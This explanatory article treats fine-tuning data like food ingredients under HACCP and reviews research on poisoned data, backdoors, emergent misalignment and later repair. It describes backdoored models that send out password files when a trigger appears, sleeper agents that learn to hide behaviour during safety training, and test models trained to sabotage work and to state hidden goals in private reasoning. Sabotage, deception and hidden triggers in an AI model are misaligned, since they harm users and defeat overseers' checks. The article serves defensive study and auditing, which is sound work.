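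A screen for mixtures would have to look for contrasts between groups of rows. For example, the firm could train a simple classifier to tell the contractor's rows from the staff's and see which words it relies on. If "Aurora kettle" appears in 50 of the contractor's rows and none of the staff's, somebody should read those 50. Nobody would need to know the trigger in advance. However, the method would produce many false alarms, because two suppliers always differ in harmless ways, and it would miss a trigger that appears in both sources.

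Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal the source, such as templates or tags, before mixing. They haven't tested this as a defence, though the German backdoor disappeared when they removed the names. A firm can easily give every row the same system prompt and layout, but it can't remove product names from customer complaints without spoiling the summaries.

Their result also affects the advice to record where each row came from. The firm should keep that record in a separate file, because a source label inside the training text, such as the "mk-2f" tag, could become a trigger.

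The firm's next option is a trial fine-tune, in which it trains a throwaway copy of the model and tests it before training the real one. This is an evaluation done early, while the firm can still delete rows from the training data. It seems well suited to emergent misalignment. Evans reports that the models trained on secure and insecure code diverged very early in training, and a referee puts the divergence at about 40 steps. A short trial followed by a few dozen open questions might therefore be enough to detect the problem.

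Backdoors are harder to find this way. A trial on the contractor's rows alone could miss exactly the effect that the full mixture produces. A trial on a small sample of the mixture has a similar weakness, because the effect depends on the number of poisoned rows as well as their share. The regression formula gives a rough idea of the loss:

| Size of the trial | Poisoned rows | Clean rows | Share of the trait tied to the trigger |
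|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| One tenth | 500 | 10,000 | 24% |
| One hundredth | 50 | 1,000 | 3% |

Only the full trial comes close to showing the real danger, and it takes as much compute as the training it is meant to protect. Even with a full trial, a tester in the German experiment who never mentioned Michael would have seen no German answers.

Unlike row-by-row screens, a full trial can measure the effect of the contractor's file, including any interaction with the rest of the data. The firm can train one copy of the model with the contractor's rows and one without, then compare them. It would need several runs of each, because results vary so much with the random seed.

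The last reply is to control where the data come from, which may be the best control available for subliminal learning. Teacher and student have to share a starting model, so the firm can ask each supplier which model, if any, wrote the answers, and refuse those from a relative of the model it plans to train. The rule is clear, and staff can apply it at receipt even though no inspection of the text would reveal the hazard. It fails if the supplier lies or doesn't know, and a contractor who buys answers from someone else may well not know.

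The rule also doesn't cover the bird names or the cheating answers, which needed no teacher. For those, the firm has to trust whoever chose the examples. In HACCP terms, that is a prerequisite programme, and it is stricter than a signed specification because the firm would need to know how the supplier produced the rows, which people and models took part, and why any group of rows has a feature that the others lack.

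## Controls during and after training

In the HACCP decision tree, a check on the data before training is a critical control point only if no later step can deal with the hazard. For salmonella, cooking is such a later step, called a kill step. A kill step for fine-tuning would have to undo the harm from rows that screening missed while keeping what the firm wanted the model to learn. Researchers have tried many methods, and several work well against one hazard but hardly at all against another.

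### Adding refusals and limiting weight changes

The simplest defence during training is to mix in examples of the behaviour the firm wants to keep, such as refusals of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues tested this on the same contaminated files they used for GradShield. With the "obedient agent" conversations, the added safety examples lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 75% to 8%. With openly harmful answers, they lowered it only from 98% to 93%, and the result was just as poor when the rest of the file contained news articles, arithmetic or science questions. GradShield lowered the ASR to 1% on both kinds of data.

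One plausible reason for the difference is that the "obedient agent" rows contain no harmful requests, so the added refusals are the only examples of how to answer one. In the openly harmful file, the refusals are mixed with rows that train the model to comply. The proportions may matter too, since Qi and colleagues had better results in 2023 when they matched 100 harmful examples with 100 refusals.

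Another approach limits how the weights can change. Safe LoRA does this just after training, by projecting the weight changes onto a direction associated with safety training. If the change were (3, 4) and the safe direction ran along the first axis, the projection would reduce it to (3, 0). In tests by Hu and colleagues, the ASR after Safe LoRA was 99% on the openly harmful data and 62% on the "obedient agent" data. The second figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 29 points, so it may not be a real improvement on 75%.

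Hu and colleagues were comparing their own method with its rivals, and more careful tuning might improve Safe LoRA's results. But tuning is unlikely to explain a gap between 99% and 1%. Neither defence works as a kill step for openly harmful examples. The firm can still test the finished model and reject it, which protects customers but wastes the training run.

### Keeping misalignment from spreading

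The results are better for emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow flaw makes a model behave badly in general. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences that a provider could apply to any customer's fine-tuning job. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 5,400 rows of insecure code, or of subtly bad legal, medical or security advice, and then asked it general questions.

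Two of the defences penalise the model for drifting from the original. The first adds a term to the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × D(new model, original model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every possible next word the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more. The constant λ sets how strongly drift is penalized. The other penalty, LDIFS, measures the distance between the two models' internal representations instead of their predictions.

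Two more defences push the model towards bad behaviour during training. In preventive steering, the provider adds a persona vector for "evil" to the model's representations during training and removes it afterwards. The vector already makes the bad answers in the training data likely, so fitting them requires less change to the weights in that direction. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but uses a system prompt that describes the model as an evil, malicious assistant. Customers then use the model without that prompt.

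The last defence mixes in harmless conversations, amounting to 5% of the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues tried random conversations and also a selected set. To select them, they compared the loss of an aligned model on each answer with the average loss of several misaligned models:

score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score from exploding when the aligned loss is close to zero. If an answer has a loss of 0.8 in the aligned model and 1.2 in the misaligned ones, its score is about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model finds unnatural, so training on it should pull the model away from misalignment. They left out refusals, which scored highly but made the trained model less coherent.

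The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over the four data sets, and the effect of each defence on two harmless tasks. One task is arithmetic with the meanings of the signs swapped. The other is school mathematics, trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers instead of showing it examples.

| Defence | Misaligned answers | Correct with swapped signs | Correct in school mathematics |
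|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30% | 91% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0% | 88% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 29% | – |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 35% | 38% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 35% | 91% |
| Random conversations | 2.2% | 29% | 91% |
| Selected conversations | 1.0% | 36% | – |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped signs at all, because the task requires answers to which the original model assigns very low probability. This shouldn't be much of a problem for a firm that wants two-line summaries, since the original model can already summarise. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalty did no harm. Preventive steering was the most effective defence, but under reinforcement learning it lowered the model's mathematics score below the 66% it got before training. Inoculation prompting did better on a model with 32 billion weights than it did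 here.

Selected conversations are the best of the five defences overall. They cut misalignment about twentyfold and left both harmless example-based tasks intact. A provider would have to do the scoring only once and could use the results for many customers. Most of these figures come from single runs, though, so small differences between defences mean little.

However, the selected conversations only stopped the flaw from spreading. After training on insecure code, the protected model still gave bad answers to 53% of coding questions, compared with 52% for the unprotected one. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success, because they wanted a defence that lets customers teach narrow behaviour. The firm with the Aurora kettle rows would not, because its model would still leave electric shocks out of the summaries, even if it did not become hostile.

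### Repair with a few hundred good examples

A firm could also train first and repair the model afterwards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps (about 120 examples), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

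Repairing a misaligned model with good data takes little effort compared with most safety measures. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that unrelated good data mainly suppresses the spread of the misalignment, while good data of the same kind does more to reverse the original training. They limit their claim to this type of misalignment.

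To choose repair data of the same kind, the firm has to know what was wrong with its file. If it knows that, it could usually delete the bad rows and retrain instead. Repair is more attractive when retraining is expensive, or when the firm has inherited a model without its training data.

Repair is also becoming easier to automate. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes AI agents that design and test their own repair methods. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, received a score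 and tried again.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full run would cost under $1,000 in model use, not counting training hardware.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. For each of the seven failures these ideas covered, the best automated method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the automated methods, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

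The agents repaired ordinary released models, not models damaged by bad fine-tuning data. The method might well restore lost refusals, which resemble the jailbreak failure, but the study doesn't test this. The method also needs good benchmarks for each failure. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the study used three to five per failure. A firm that doesn't know its model omits electric shocks has no benchmark for the agents to work towards.

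### Misalignment that returns in the training context

The repair of GPT-4o looked complete partly because of the questions Wang and colleagues asked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of repair, training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The repaired model almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. The rate was ten times as high when they added a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, which made the same questions look a little like the coding data.

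The tenfold higher rate was still only 0.41%, so the repair had removed most of the problem. Mixing the good and bad data in one file worked much less well. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary conversations the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time under the Python prompt, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them 31% of the time. Without that prompt, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The original model gave no misaligned answers under the Python prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't cause them.

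The earlier finding that misalignment appears only once 75% of the coding data is flawed comes from Wang and colleagues' tests with ordinary questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues used the Python prompt, they found misalignment with as little as 5% insecure code, although they diluted it with conversations rather than secure code.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained something poisonous, while the rest were safe and had no fish. The model behaved normally when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 9% of its answers were misaligned when the road trip was changed to a fishing trip. Fish was just the feature that distinguished the poisonous recipes from the safe ones, and nobody had chosen it as a trigger for general bad behaviour.

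The same thing happened with explanations that make the bad behaviour acceptable. Insecure code had seemed nearly harmless as training data when the user asked for it for a class. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on those examples gave misaligned answers 7% of the time when the question mentioned preparing class materials. (For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%.)

Inoculation prompting has a stronger form of this weakness, because the prompt that excuses the behaviour can become a trigger for it. In one test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When asked for their name in that format, models trained without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Most models trained with inoculation almost never did, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back. Some other prompts also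 triggered the behaviour, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt had much narrower side effects, so the result depends a good deal on the wording.

The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own answers. After inoculated training on false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original prompt 12% of the time if it had written the false answers itself, and 22% if another model had. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Dubiński and colleagues think both conditions are probably closer to how Anthropic uses inoculation prompting, so Anthropic's models may be less affected. But Clarke and colleagues found a related effect when the clean part of the mixture was a model's own honest answers.

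For a firm with a single-purpose model, the feature that triggers the bad behaviour may be present all the time. In use, the summarising model will receive customer conversations in the same layout and under the same system prompt as in training. A standard safety benchmark contains none of these features, so the model could look safer on the benchmark than it is in use. The firm can check for this with little extra work by running its safety questions a second time with the production system prompt and layout, and a third time with any features that only the contractor's rows have.

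### Backdoors since *Sleeper Agents*

Many people's pessimism about removing backdoors goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and then applied standard safety training. The trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in a system prompt, an example given in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better and hide the behaviour.

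Later experiments suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can remove much of a backdoor, though not reliably all of it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave three coding models a backdoor that made them send a file of passwords to an attacker when the code contained a certain comment. Before further training, the backdoor worked every time. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks, it worked 8% of the time in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest.

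Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then had almost no effect on the rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a one-point change is a single answer. When the researchers put the comment at the earliest possible place in the conversation, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%.

A fall from 100% to 7% is a fourteenfold reduction, far short of what cooking or canning achieves against bacteria. An attacker may also get more than one attempt. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 52%. If each has a 20% chance, that rises to 89%. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who prepares for the later training can make a backdoor much more durable.

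The backdoor in this study was in the base model, so no check on the developer's fine-tuning data would have found it. The developer has to treat the base model as an ingredient too, with a supplier and a record.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a kill step for an unknown trigger. The defender doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or what would trigger it. They install a backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that unlearning the known backdoor also removes any unknown one.

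In 115 experiments with Qwen3 8B, installing the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In some other cases, the original trigger survived but now set off the defender's action. After the unlearning step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The best version, which taught the model simply to carry on with the user's task, brought the attack below 5% in 21 of 22 runs and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

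Backdoors were harder to remove when one model had several. Installing the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them, although unlearning the defender's backdoor still brought 19 of 21 below 5%. Even after a successful removal, Huang and colleagues could find traces of the original trigger in the model's middle layers, so the model still seemed to detect the trigger even though it no longer acted on it.

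A provider relying on this method would have to apply it to every model, since it wouldn't know which ones were contaminated. The evidence also covers only one small model and backdoors with conspicuous effects, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Nobody has shown that the method works on a habit like leaving one sentence out of a summary. For backdoors, the answer to the third question is therefore no for now, though this is less certain than it would have been in 2024.

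Subliminal traits have received even less attention. None of the repair studies described here includes them, so a firm can't count on a later step to remove a trait it hasn't noticed.

### Filtering compared with later safeguards

Few studies test filtering and later safeguards side by side. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Deep Ignorance*, which covers pretraining. This is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of general text. The researchers wanted models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and tested for that knowledge indirectly, with questions on harmless but related biology.

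They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which were about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

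The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts the model's representations of a dangerous topic. Before any tampering, the two approaches worked about equally well. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the biology that filtering had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with later safeguards. Circuit breaking also lost its effect quickly when the models were fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the filtered models were unaffected.

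Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information pasted into the prompt, but circuit breaking mostly did. Using both gave the best protection overall, though no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues give a reason to doubt that filtering fine-tuning data must also beat later repair. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but works less well for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which need no particular facts.

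Most hazards in fine-tuning data are tendencies in how the model behaves. A chat model that loses its refusals usually gives dangerous answers from knowledge it already had, and deleting rows from the fine-tuning file can't remove that knowledge. Deletion works better for private facts. If a customer's home address appears in one of the 1,300 conversations and nowhere else, deleting it before training guarantees that the model never learns it, which no later safeguard can guarantee.

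### How many tests it takes to find a trigger

Because repair is so uneven, much depends on testing the finished model. The firm has an advantage over a food producer here, because it can ask a model three million questions without using it up or changing it.

Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, and the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. By the same arithmetic as for food samples, a million random prompts have about a 63% chance of including the trigger, and three million have about a 95% chance. If the backdoor works only 20% of the time, as in one of the models that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned, the firm needs about 15 million prompts for a 95% chance of observing the misbehavior.

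Software can send three million prompts, but something also has to judge the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand would raise 3,000 false alarms and about three real ones. Random prompts would also never include an invented word, however many were sent.

The firm can do much better by taking its test prompts from the training data. If the file mentions 500 products, 20 test complaints about each would take 10,000 prompts, including 20 about the Aurora kettle. Even if the model left out the shock only half the time, about ten summaries would omit it. The firm doesn't have to guess which product is suspicious, but it needs a judge that compares each summary with its conversation. This test would miss a trigger that combines two products, because 500 products make nearly 125,000 pairs.

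A model's internal activity may reveal problems that its answers don't. Wang and colleagues identified a feature in GPT-4o's representations that they associate with a "toxic persona". The feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. Its activity correctly distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. But they found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, and an unknown problem may show up differently in a model's representations.

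### An audit of five models

Skilled auditors can also look for bad behaviour without knowing what form it takes. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were benign. An automated agent put the models through about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

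The researcher classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. The automated agent, working alone, exposed only one saboteur.

The agent's notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage, including cases where a model wrote in its private reasoning that it had a hidden goal. But the agent lost those findings when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report and a set of average scores. The benign models also behaved oddly now and then, so the averages for two of the saboteurs looked no worse than theirs. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

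A firm can apply this to its own safety tests. Suppose a model scores 10 out of 10 for harm in 5 of 2,000 conversations and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.02, so it would meet any sensible pass mark. Requiring someone to read the 20 worst conversations before release would stop the model.

The saboteurs were fairly easy to catch. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to hide. The models also sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. The audit would be much harder with a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or one that behaved well whenever it recognised a test. On the other hand, the benign models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores, and the automated agent could have caught them by itself.
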